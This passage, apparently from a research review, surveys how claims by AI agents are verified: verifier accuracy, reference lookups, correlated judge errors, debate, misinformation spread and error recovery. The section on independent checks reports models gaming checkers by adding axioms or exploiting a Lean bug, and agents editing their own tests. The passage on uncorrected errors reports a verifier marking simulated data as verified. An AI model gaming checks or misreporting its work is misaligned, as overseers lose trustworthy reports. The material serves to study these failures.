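3. A model scores the run twice, first from the history of the agent's actions and then with the screenshots. Where the two conflict, the screenshots override the agent's claims.
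4. A separate pass looks for side effects that nobody requested, such as buying a warranty along with a product.
5. A model decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

Choosing screenshots separately for each criterion matters because the decisive detail may appear only once in a long run. In one shopping task, the agent miscopied the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron", and comparison with the screenshots exposed the error.

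Rosset and colleagues compared the system with two earlier verifiers, WebVoyager and WebJudge, on runs that people had labelled as successes or failures. In-house experts labelled 140 runs, and annotators from the outside company Browserbase labelled 106. Each cell gives the in-house result first and the outside result second. Cohen's kappa measures agreement with the human labels beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

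| Verifier and model | False acceptance | False rejection | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% | 0.31 / 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% | 0.43 / 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% | 0.44 / 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% | 0.33 / 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% | 0.64 / 0.58 |

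The outside figures are more reliable, because the team used the in-house runs to develop the verifier. Rosset and colleagues attribute the improvement to the design rather than the model. That holds for overall agreement, but on the in-house runs, switching WebVoyager to the newer model was enough to cut its false acceptances from 45% to 10%, though it also rejected many more good runs.

The verifier agreed with the outside annotators about as well as they agreed with one another, but the annotators' kappa was just 0.53 to 0.57, so the labels are uncertain. When the annotators saw the verifier's reasoning, they reversed 16.6% of their judgements of success or failure, nearly always from success to failure.

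The published rates imply that only about one in six of the outside runs succeeded, so more than a third of the runs the verifier accepted had failed, even though it accepted only 8% of failed runs.

### Lookups in source documents

A lookup compares a claim with a document or catalogue that someone else maintains. For the academic references that *HALLMARK* examines, a match shows that a work with those details exists. It does not show whether the work supports the sentence that cites it, and the benchmark does not test this. Deciding whether a reference matches also takes judgement, because an invented title may differ from a real one by a single word, such as "Attention Is All You Want" instead of "Attention Is All You Need".

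A missing record is harder to interpret because CrossRef, OpenAlex and arXiv each cover only part of the literature, and a real paper is often absent from one of them. To isolate this problem, HALLMARK applied three rules to the same lookups in those databases. The first three rows of the table show the results. The last column assumes that 2% of references are invented.

| Method | Invented references caught | Real references flagged | Flags that are right |
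|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database has no match | 83.5% | 72.9% | 2% |
| Flag if fewer than half have a match | 41.7% | 20.1% | 4% |
| Flag only if none has a match | 25.1% | 4.9% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 without lookups | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with up to five lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| bibtex-updater | 82.0% | 5.1% | 25% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

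If *p* is the share of references that are invented, *d* the share of invented references caught and *f* the share of real references flagged, then the share of flags that are right is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If 200 of 10,000 references are invented, GPT-5.1 without lookups catches 167 of them but also flags 4,028 real ones. With lookups, it catches 193 and flags 4,684 real ones. The lookups find 26 more invented references but add about 650 false alarms, and 24 of every 25 flags are still wrong.

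The strictest database rule raises few false alarms because it flags a reference only when all three databases lack it. But it misses references that attach false details to a real title. The rule-based tool bibtex-updater also looks for contradictions, such as an identifier that leads to a different paper. In the last row, it passes only the cases it can't decide, about a fifth of the total, to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same team developed the tool alongside the benchmark, so the results in these two rows are best read as an upper bound.

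Lookups can also fail, as when another database, Semantic Scholar, refused the team's requests during the study. HALLMARK's preliminary check avoids misreading such a failure as "no record found". It flags an identifier only when the registry reports that the identifier doesn't exist, and it gives no verdict after a network error or a rate limit. Any external check needs a similar third result, besides pass and fail, for when it cannot run.

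### Evidence that travels with the conversation

Agents also make claims that rest on what other agents told them earlier. In *Grounded Continuation*, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) check whether a reply depends on premises that the participants have since abandoned. A language model called the Interpreter sorts each message into one or more of eight operations, such as observing a fact, proposing a hypothesis or revising one. Ordinary software then updates a map of what each claim rests on and whether the claim still stands. To check a reply, the software starts at the claim's record in the map and traces back through the records that support it. The reply passes only if all of these records still stand.

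In the purchasing example, C's spring plan relies on the entry "contract ends 31 March", which has the wrong date. The plan passes the check until someone revises that entry, because the check tests only whether the plan agrees with the recorded conversation.

He and colleagues prove that the software gives the exact answer for the map it has, but the map depends on the Interpreter. On a 13-message debugging conversation that the team wrote, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled 63% of messages exactly right, and the small model Qwen2.5-7B 29%.

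The main experiments tested the map as a source of evidence for answering questions. On a benchmark where new facts replace old ones, five models answered 94–98% of simple questions correctly with the map and 46–95% with ordinary retrieval. The benchmark supplied the new facts in structured form. In a smaller trial, with three of the models and the shorter fact lists, accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points when GPT-4o extracted the new facts from raw text. On long open-ended conversations, the map scored 0.249 and retrieval scored 0.202 when someone had revised a premise, and the map made almost no difference otherwise. These results support using the map as a memory, but they don't measure how often the check would pass an unsupported reply in a working team of agents.

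Pramāṇa, Kadaboina's proposed message format, attaches the means of checking to each claim that an agent sends. There are four types of claim, each with its own check:

- For a measurement, the verifier fetches the source record and compares the value.
- For a citation, it fetches the source and looks for the quoted passage.
- For an inference, it applies the named rule to the premises again.
- For an analogy, it recalculates how similar the two cases are.

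The result is "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable". The message also carries a digital fingerprint of the source, which reveals any later change to it.

A verified measurement or citation shows that the source contained the stated value or passage. The source may still be false, and Pramāṇa can't stop an adversary from inventing one. If a language model checks an inference, a second run may give a different verdict, so the record mainly lets an auditor see what happened the first time. The format also lets an analogy with no recorded similarity score pass as long as the calculation produces any number.

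Kadaboina tested the protocol's logic and code. An automatic search through 38,563 states of small models of the protocol found no violation of its rules, including the rule that no claim reaches a user without a verification record. The software passes 84 tests, and a worked insurance example runs on mock data. Kadaboina designed the format for regulated industries, but its use there is still only a proposal. Checking inferences that combine claims from several agents is also only a proposal, though these inferences matter most when one agent's claim becomes another's premise.

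### What makes a check independent

An external check is independent only if the claimant cannot control the evidence, the test or the record of the verdict.

An agent that writes the document it cites can create its own evidence. An agent on a website can't forge the screenshots that the harness takes, but it determines what they can show by choosing which pages to open. The verifier should be able to fetch evidence itself, preferably from a second source that the claimant can't edit.

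Lean shows why the claimant must not control the test. If a model can add an axiom to the problem file, it can "prove" the theorem by citing the axiom. Older versions of Lean also had a bug that let a command report success without the kernel's usual check, and at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on that bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that models trained to pass a checker will find such loopholes. A coding agent can cheat more easily if it can edit its own tests. The Universal Verifier removes one form of this control by writing the criteria before anyone sees the work, and file permissions like TeamBench's can remove another.

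The record of the verdict needs the same protection, because an agent that can edit it can turn a rejection into a pass. Pramāṇa signs each verdict and keeps an audit trail that agents can only add to. *Grounded Continuation* assumes that an attacker cannot alter the conversation record or the map, so the harness would have to prevent such changes.

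## Do several checkers catch more than one?

Several checkers together usually catch more errors than the average checker alone, but rarely more than the best one in the group, because language models tend to be wrong about the same cases. Giving the checkers different evidence helps much more than adding checkers or letting them talk longer.

### Why independent votes help

The case for a panel of checkers rests on Condorcet's jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, and each voter has the same probability of being right, independently of the others. If that probability is above one half, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, approaching certainty. If it is below one half, a larger group does worse.

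If each checker is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of three checkers will be wrong 10.4% of the time. All three err 0.8% of the time (0.2³), and exactly two err 9.6% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8). With nine checkers, the majority is wrong about 2% of the time. But if each checker is right only 40% of the time, the majority of nine is right 27% of the time.

Some real verifiers fall into the below-one-half case on wrong claims, where the false-acceptance rate matters rather than overall accuracy. In TeamBench, Gemini-3 Flash approved 77% of failing work. Three independent verifiers with that rate would approve 87% of it by majority vote. Requiring all three to approve would cut this to 46%, but would also reject 46% of the good work. Majority voting reduces false approvals only if each verifier approves less than half of the failing work, and the reduction can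 be modest. Three independent verifiers with GPT-5.4 Mini's rate of 36% would still approve 30%.

### How shared errors shrink a panel

All of these figures assume independence. When checkers have correlated errors, a standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent votes they are worth. For *n* checkers whose errors have an average correlation of *r*,

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

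The correlation, *r*, is 0 if one checker's mistakes don't help predict another's, and 1 if they always err on the same cases. The average of *n* correlated votes varies as much from case to case as the average of a smaller number of independent votes, called the effective number. As the panel grows, the effective number levels off at 1/*r*.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. In the main test, the models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli marked each answer right or wrong and measured how strongly the judges' errors were correlated. The average across all 36 pairs of judges was 0.391, which gave 2.18 effective votes. At that correlation, adding judges could not bring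 the total above 2.6. On RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses, the average correlation was 0.44, so the nine judges counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, and its best member on 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges kept their individual error patterns but voted independently, the panel reached about 94%. On three other sets of questions, including RewardBench, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 sentence pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If the judges had been independent, their unanimous answers would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

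Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a "wrong" judge may have agreed with a minority of people. This ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because the correlation was even higher on RewardBench, which has definite answers. A better argument for panels is that nobody can identify the best judge without cases whose answers are already known.

A vote among models may not expose an error, because models that fail on the same question often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard of 71 models, the pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models with no obvious connection.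 In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), failing models picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

### Choosing a more varied panel

Choosing judges from different companies does little to help. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. A panel of 32 models did no better, with 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes depending on the task (Li, Yu and Li, 2026, *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*).

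In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that mixing strong models with weak ones made their judgments more independent. The table shows the results on 400 RewardBench pairs. The six leading models are the three named in the second row and three Gemini models.

| Panel | Average correlation | Effective votes | Average judge's accuracy | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
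| Five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 66% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
| Six leading models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 89% | 90.0% |
| Six leading and five small open models | 0.19 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

Adding five much weaker judges to the six leading models improved the vote by 1.5 points. The three-model panel still did best, even though it had the fewest effective votes. Hossain and colleagues point out that the formula measures lost information and does not predict how often the majority will be right. On a second set of questions, about safety, the leading models had a smaller advantage, and the mixed panel scored 71.3% against 68.0% for the three-model panel.

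Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with panels of five and seven judges. They started with the most accurate judges and replaced at most two. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth for accuracy, and the replacements between 15th and 32nd. A measure of the panel's diversity rose by 25–56%, but accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 points. The removed judges had mostly duplicated one another. Choosing the swaps required labelled data.

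### What debate adds to a vote

In a debate, agents read one another's answers and may change their own. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, used a typical procedure with three copies of one model:

1. Each agent receives the question. Some also receive extra information.
2. The agents speak in a fixed order, giving an answer and their reasons.
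3. They go round again, and each agent can revise its answer after reading the others.
4. After the third round, they state their final answers and vote anonymously. A tie sends them into another round, up to a limit of five.

In a "consensus" version, there is no vote, and the group's answer is whatever the last speaker holds at the end.

Researchers disagree about whether step 3 helps. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models an agent as holding a probability for each possible answer and shifting towards its peers' answers. If its peers are, on average, as likely to be right as it is, the expected probability of the right answer doesn't change. A single debate may raise or lower that probability, but the average gain comes from the vote, which the agents could have held without debating.

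The result depends on that symmetry. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with a theory in which a response that strongly fits the truth raises the expected correctness of the next round. *When Debate Helps* (2026) supports the idea that debate needs good material to work with, since debate produced larger gains where the first proposals left more room for improvement. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that debate can also improve the average if agents give more weight to confident peers and confidence goes with being right.

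### Harmful and helpful revisions

That condition is hard to meet. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, had small open models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed them how a panel of peers had supposedly voted and let them answer again. The panel always disagreed with the model and gave no arguments, so the test isolated social pressure. Hu counted a revision as harmful if the model abandoned a right answer and helpful if it abandoned a wrong one.

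Ideally, a system would block harmful revisions and allow helpful ones. Changing an answer is harmful exactly when that answer was right, so a filter has to detect whether the model's original answer was right. Hu tested how well the models' stated confidence, output probabilities and internal activity predicted this. The AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.89 (guessing gives 0.5). A filter based on confidence caught about 95% of harmful revisions only by also blocking most of the helpful ones.

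Hu also altered the models' internal activity along a direction associated with being correct. At moderate strengths, this changed how often the models revised, but the rates of harmful and helpful revision rose and fell together. At the strongest setting, it cut one 3-billion-parameter model's harmful revisions to 35% of their usual rate and helpful ones to 69%, but a larger model showed no such effect. Hu rejects this as a remedy because it loses so many good revisions, though it might still help where harmful revisions are much more common.

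When many agents revise together, the group's starting point largely determines the result. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, groups ended with the right answer 71–100% of the time when they started mostly right and 0–32% of the time when they started mostly wrong. On the harder questions, where they started mostly wrong, they settled confidently on a wrong answer 25–55% of the time. Increasing the group from 6 agents to 24 made no difference, nor did hiding the agents' confidence from one another. Groups of different models scored 60–66%, below their best member's 71–77%, but this finding is the least certain because most groups used closely related models.

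### When a debate corrects a misinformed agent

Becker and colleagues instead tested errors that came from outside, by giving some of the agents a passage with false information about the question. None of the agents intended to deceive. To see what the discussion added, the researchers compared each debate with a vote among three separate answers, giving the same number of answerers the false passage.

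With one misinformed agent out of three, the debate was never significantly better than the plain vote, and on questions of moral judgment it was 7 to 12 points worse. The two informed agents protected the group by outvoting the third, but discussion gave the third a chance to persuade them. In a further test with five agents, only 10–36% of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one. A majority can therefore correct the group's answer without convincing the misinformed agent, which could then write its belief into a shared memory.

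With two or three misinformed agents, debate beat the plain vote by up to 24 points. Two of the three models improved on every set of questions, and the third on only some. This seems to contradict Hu, whose groups rarely recovered from a bad start. The difference is probably that the misinformed agents had often known the right answer before reading the misleading passage, so their peers could argue them back to it, while Hu's agents shared the misconception. Even so, debates in which all three agents had read the passage scored 16 to 45 points lower than one agent answering without it.

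Becker and colleagues found that misinformed agents spread their answers by disagreeing more often and by speaking late, not by being more persuasive than other dissenters. Peers adopted a misinformed agent's answer in 24–62% of cases when that agent spoke last, and in at most 17% when it spoke first. Under the consensus rule, a misinformed last speaker also makes the group's decision.

A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy when the agents decided by vote, with no significant loss when the information was true. Adding a verifier to list unsupported claims after the agents had stated their solutions, but before the vote, never raised accuracy and lowered it by 7 to 8 points for two models on the moral questions. These debates used only passages that two other models had confirmed as misleading, so ordinary mistakes in a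 document would probably lower accuracy less.

Debate also uses more computation than voting. Becker and colleagues' debates used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, while the plain votes used 900 to 4,800. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that a single agent given the same amount of computation usually matched or beat teams on multi-step reasoning, except when the input text was badly corrupted.

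### Collective false recall

Repeated social pressure can also change what an agent later "remembers". A false memory shared by many people is called the Mandela effect, after the widespread belief that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models for a similar effect, using 4,838 multiple-choice questions.

Each model first answered alone, then joined a group whose other members all argued for the same plausible wrong answer. In one version, the others were ordinary peers. In another, they played five roles: one proposed the error, one invented details, one declared a consensus, one posed as an expert, and one expressed doubts before giving in. The model answered either immediately or later, in a new conversation that contained only a summary of the discussion.

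The main measure was the share of questions that a model had answered correctly alone and then got wrong. The table's first column of results shows the error rates of five models when they answered alone, and the later columns show the main measure.

| Model | Errors when alone | Ordinary peers, at once | Ordinary peers, from the summary | Assigned roles, at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.6% | 27.4% | 3.0% | 31.0% |
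| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.5% | 15.5% | 11.3% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4o | 26.0% | 46.0% | 36.5% | 56.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.6% | 61.7% | 85.1% | 99.5% |

GPT-5 mostly recovered once it was out of the conversation, but Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly did. For Llama 3.1 8B, the summary was more misleading than the discussion.

The table leaves out the fourth condition, assigned roles followed by a summary, because its published figures conflict. GPT-5 reportedly lost only 1.7% of its right answers, which could have raised its total error rate from 17.6% to 19% at most, yet the reported rate is 39.3%. Ten of the 13 models have the same problem. The figures for the other three conditions are consistent.

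Xu and colleagues tried two prompts as remedies. The first told the model to start by settling on its own answer and to demand a reason for changing it. The second told it to examine how the group was trying to influence it. When GPT-4o faced assigned roles, the first prompt cut the share of lost answers from 56.0% to 17.0%, and the second cut it to 25.2%.

They also fine-tuned models on examples of resisting false accounts. The share of right answers that Llama lost to false accounts fell from 99.5% to 18.2%, but the model now disagreed with its peers so often that it lost 38.5% of its right answers even when they gave the right answer too. Adding examples of accepting good guidance cut that loss to 1.1%, with 21.5% still lost to false accounts. These percentages cover only questions that the model had already answered correctly, so they don't measure whether it would accept a correction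 when it was wrong. Hu's results suggest that it would lose that ability.

### When to call another verifier

A common way to limit extra checks is to run them only when the vote is close. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, tested this with seven models judging computer programs. The extra check ran some of a program's tests, and its result replaced one of the seven votes. Replacing one vote can change only a 4–3 result, so the system needed to run the tests for only 16.2% of programs. Accuracy rose from 82.4% to 85.6% when the test result replaced a vote on the majority's side.

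The same tests scored 87.6% with no panel, and the best single judge scored 87.2%. The rule also couldn't correct most of the panel's mistakes, because 370 of the 569 came in votes that were not close. The extra verifier could fix those only if it were able to overrule the whole panel, and then it would no longer be obvious which votes to check.

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) calculates this exactly for nine agents voting on a yes-or-no question. In 90% of cases, each agent errs independently 20% of the time. In the other 10%, most of the agents are wrong because of a shared failure, such as all nine reading the same outdated contract. An extra verifier, which errs 2% of the time in both situations, can replace the group's verdict. Close votes are 5–4 or 6–3 splits. The table compares two severities of shared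 failure, and its second and third rows follow directly from the model's probabilities.

| | Agents err 80% of the time in a shared failure | Agents err 90% of the time in a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| All verdicts wrong, before checks | 11.57% | 11.75% |
| Close votes wrong, before checks | 15.9% | 9.4% |
| Unanimous votes wrong, before checks | 10.0% | 24.3% |
| Verdicts wrong after checking close votes | 7.93% | 9.98% |
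| Verdicts wrong after the same number of random checks | 9.06% | 9.41% |
| Verdicts wrong after checking where the expected gain is largest | 7.93% | 6.73% |

Checking close votes works at 80% because close votes are wrong more often than the average vote. At 90%, they are wrong less often than average, so random checks do better.

The reversal comes from the unanimous votes. Out of 10,000 cases, 9,000 are ordinary, and all nine agents are right in about 1,208 of those (0.8⁹ × 9,000). The other 1,000 are shared failures. If each agent errs in 80% of these, all nine are wrong in about 134. If each errs in 90%, all nine are wrong in about 387, and nearly a quarter of unanimous verdicts are false. When a bad source misleads the agents more often, fewer of them dissent, so a close-vote rule is less likely to catch the error.

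In real panels, unanimous verdicts may be more or less reliable than split ones. In Kohli's test, 9.1% of unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with 36.9% where at least one judge disagreed, which supports checking disagreements. But those judges were not relying on a shared document that might have been false, as agents with a shared memory often are. If the memory also counts copies of one claim as independent support, the agents' agreement looks even stronger. Krishnamaneni and Kurni recommend checking a sample of votes at every margin, including unanimous ones, against trusted answers, and recording which sources the agents had in common.

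The extra verifier also has to avoid the failure the others share. If it is always wrong in those cases, checking every verdict at the 80% setting raises the error rate from 11.57% to 11.80%. In the purchasing example, a tenth agent that opens only the original contract would also confirm 31 March.

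## What happens after an error is found?

Errors often remain after they are found. A system can be good at detecting that something is wrong but bad at correcting it, which requires finding the faulty claim, changing it without damaging anything else, and dealing with any work that agents have already based on it.

### Errors that agents noticed and kept

The best evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who traced 95 failed runs back to their first errors. Most of the runs were by teams answering research questions. They also recorded whether anyone flagged a problem and whether the response removed it.

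Errors typically entered 18% of the way through a run. In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error, and in 60 of those (88%) an agent had that evidence but did not act on it. No agent mentioned the evidence in 41 of these 60 runs. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

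An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%). In 17 of these, the agent that had made the error or its orchestrator raised the flag. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually with a new plan or a retry. No response removed all of the faulty state, and only four removed part of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief behind it. In the purchasing example, C might find that the expensive replacement stock has sold out and look for a third supplier without questioning the date.

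The zero needs careful interpretation because the sample contains only failed runs. A team that fully corrected its only error would probably have succeeded, so its run would not be in the sample. Some of the failed runs do contain successful repairs, but a different error then caused the failure. The study therefore shows how correction goes wrong in failed runs, but it can't show how often correction works overall.

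The language model Claude annotated the runs, with a separate instance for each. The main check used 88 runs in which people had already labelled the step that decided the failure. Claude marked the error as starting at exactly that step in 40 runs, and within one step of it in 52. It marked an earlier step in 37 runs, which is reasonable because a plan can contain an error before anyone acts on it, and a later step in 11, which Wang and colleagues inspected by hand. Each record also cites particular lines of the run, so readers can check it. But the comparison with human labels tests only where an error began, not Claude's judgement that some piece of evidence contradicted it, so the 72% and 88% are less secure than the figures for location.

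Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of these 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the brief or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have started again with the same fault. In the other four, the error had already spread to state shared with other agents.

Recovery still helps a lot when it works, as a small calculation in the same paper shows. Suppose each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of causing a permanent failure. Without recovery, about 10% of runs complete 100 steps without a permanent failure. With a 25% chance of clearing an existing error at each step, about 60% do.

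### Six responses and how they fail

| Response | In the purchasing example | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | A reads the contract again | A repeats the mistake, or repeats an action that had already succeeded |
| Revise | A reconsiders its entry with no new evidence | A keeps a wrong answer or abandons a right one |
| Send back with evidence | B gives A the amendment | A fixes the cited detail and leaves the rest of the plan alone |
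| Replace | B writes a new entry, or another agent redoes the work | Nobody checks the new version |
| Escalate | A person decides | The person looks at the wrong evidence, or becomes a bottleneck |
| Stop | The harness ends the work without an answer | Good work waits, or other software fills the gap |

A retry is harmless when an agent is only reading but risky when it has acted, because a missing confirmation doesn't mean the action failed. If the network loses the reply to an order, an agent that retries may buy the goods twice. Wang and colleagues cite two benchmarks that measure this. In UndoBench, simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. In LIMBO, leading models repeated an action that was still in progress, or that the system had delivered twice, in 56–74% of episodes.

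Ordinary software avoids duplicates by attaching a unique key to each request, so that the server can ignore repeats. Keys on every write cut duplicates in LIMBO from 28% to 4%. An agent's model writes the request anew on each attempt, so a key derived from the wording may change. The harness should therefore assign the key and reuse it for every retry.

Agents also tend to do worse after a failed attempt. When GPT-4 edited code through the SWE-agent tool, 90.5% of its edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after a failed edit. Hard edits fail more often, which must explain part of the gap. But models also become less accurate when researchers insert wrong answers into their history, so a retry in a clean context has a better chance than one with the failed attempts still in context.

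Sending work back with evidence has worked better than asking for another look. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) concluded that correction works well where reliable outside feedback exists, and found no earlier work showing success on general tasks with the model's own feedback. Pointing out where an error is may not help, though. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2025) found that doing so hurt every model tested. B should send A the amendment rather than a note that the date looks wrong.

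Replacement removes the need to persuade A, but B may overwrite good work, so someone other than B needs to check the new version.

Escalation depends on how much attention people have and where they direct it. Wang and colleagues describe an evaluation in which two systems differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy when working alone, but to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. In another experiment, 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed them. A person needs to see the disputed claim and the evidence on each side, not just a request for approval.

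Stopping seems safest when the rest of the system can recognise that a run has stopped. One part of the benchmark that Wang and colleagues used contains 58 failed runs by the Magentic-One system. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter shut down the orchestrator, and in 25 of those the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A plain text search found these cases, so they don't depend on Claude's annotations. In 21 of the 25, the failure is attributed to an agent other than the orchestrator in the benchmark's labels. A harness should record "no answer" as a separate result, so that C cannot treat the output of a crashed run as a date.

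### When a correct alarm does harm

Even if an alarm is usually right, acting on it can lower the success rate. Let *A* be the share of tasks that succeed without intervention, *f* the share of failures that the intervention rescues, and *b* the share of successes that it ruins. The success rate then changes by

(1 − *A*)*f* − *Ab*.

The intervention helps only if *A* is below *f* / (*f* + *b*). The alarm's accuracy matters only through its effect on *f* and *b*, which also depend on how well the agent handles interruption.

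In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to watch an agent's steps and predict failure. It predicted well, with an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When it put the chance of failure above 60%, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. The researchers tested each response with and without an adjustment for overconfidence. The table compares the agent alone with the best of these four versions.

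| Agent | HotPotQA, questions needing several documents | GAIA, assistant tasks with tools | ALFWorld, simulated household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

MiniMax-M2.1 lost 25 to 30 points on the first two benchmarks even with the best version, while GLM-4.7 lost little or nothing. Vasudev and colleagues calculate that even perfect prediction of failure would have gained at most 4 to 8 points, so a larger predictor would not have solved the problem. When interrupting an agent ruins more runs than it rescues, they suggest letting the agent finish several attempts and choosing among them.

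They also recommend a pilot of 50 tasks before using such a system. In their ALFWorld pilot with Qwen-3-8B, intervention rescued about 12% of the tasks the agent failed without it (*f*) and lost about 56% of those it completed without it (*b*). At those rates, intervention should help an agent that succeeds less than 18% of the time. Qwen succeeded on about 11% of the pilot tasks, and intervention did help a little. But 11% of 50 is only five or six tasks, so the estimate of *b* is very rough. An agent's results also vary from run to run, so some of the apparent rescues and losses would have happened without intervention.

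*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed that variation by splitting each run in two. The model Qwen3-14B worked on tasks from ALFWorld and, a quarter of the way through, received an outdated observation or none at all. One copy of the run then continued unchanged, while the other performed a "refresh", which requests the environment's current state. Both copies used the same settings with no random choices, so any difference in the result came from the refresh. Even this mild response caused some runs to fail that would otherwise have succeeded, though it also made some failing runs succeed.

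Xiao and colleagues then trained a router to decide when to refresh. It estimates the probability that the agent has received a faulty observation, that the run will succeed if it continues, and that it will succeed after a refresh. The router refreshes only when an observation is probably faulty, the run is likely to fail without a refresh, and a refresh is likely to help. It can also give extra weight to possible harm. Over 300 test runs, success rose from 70.33% to 73.33%, a net gain of nine runs, seven of them among the 75 with the more severely outdated observation. The router left every run with correct observations alone. The gain is modest, and the test used only one model and artificial errors.

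### Where repeated revision ends up

The same quantities determine what happens when a system revises its answers again and again. Let *A* now be the share of answers that are right before a round. The round repairs a share *f* of the wrong answers and damages a share *b* of the right ones, so the share that are right afterwards is

*A*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *A*)*f*.

Accuracy stops changing when repairs equal damage, or (1 − *A*)*f* = *Ab*. Solving for *A* gives the limit

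*A*\* = *f* / (*f* + *b*).

Each round multiplies the distance from this limit by 1 − *f* − *b*. After *t* rounds from a starting accuracy *A*₀, accuracy is therefore

*A*\* + (1 − *f* − *b*)ᵗ(*A*₀ − *A*\*).

If *f* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, the limit is 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%, wherever the system starts.

| Start | After one round | After two | After three | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 66% | 69.6% | 75% |
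| 85% | 81% | 78.6% | 77.2% | 75% |

The system that starts at 85% gets worse because it has many more right answers to damage than wrong ones to repair, even though a round is three times as likely to repair a given wrong answer as to damage a given right one. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, state the condition as a stopping rule, which is to revise only while *f* / *b* is greater than *A* / (1 − *A*). At 85%, *f* / *b* is 3 and *A* / (1 − *A*) is about 5.7, so the condition isn't met.

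Individual answers keep changing after accuracy reaches its limit. At 75%, each round turns 7.5% of all answers from right to wrong and another 7.5% from wrong to right, so accuracy stays the same while 15% of the entries change. What C reads therefore depends on when it looks.

This simple model predicts real results fairly well. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, tested it on eight language models and eight sets of questions. They estimated the rates from one round of revision, and the predicted curves closely followed accuracy over five rounds. When they set the starting accuracy artificially high or low, accuracy converged to the same value. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkovScale*, compared predicted limits with observed ones for one language model on five mathematics benchmarks and found an average error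 of 2.9 points.

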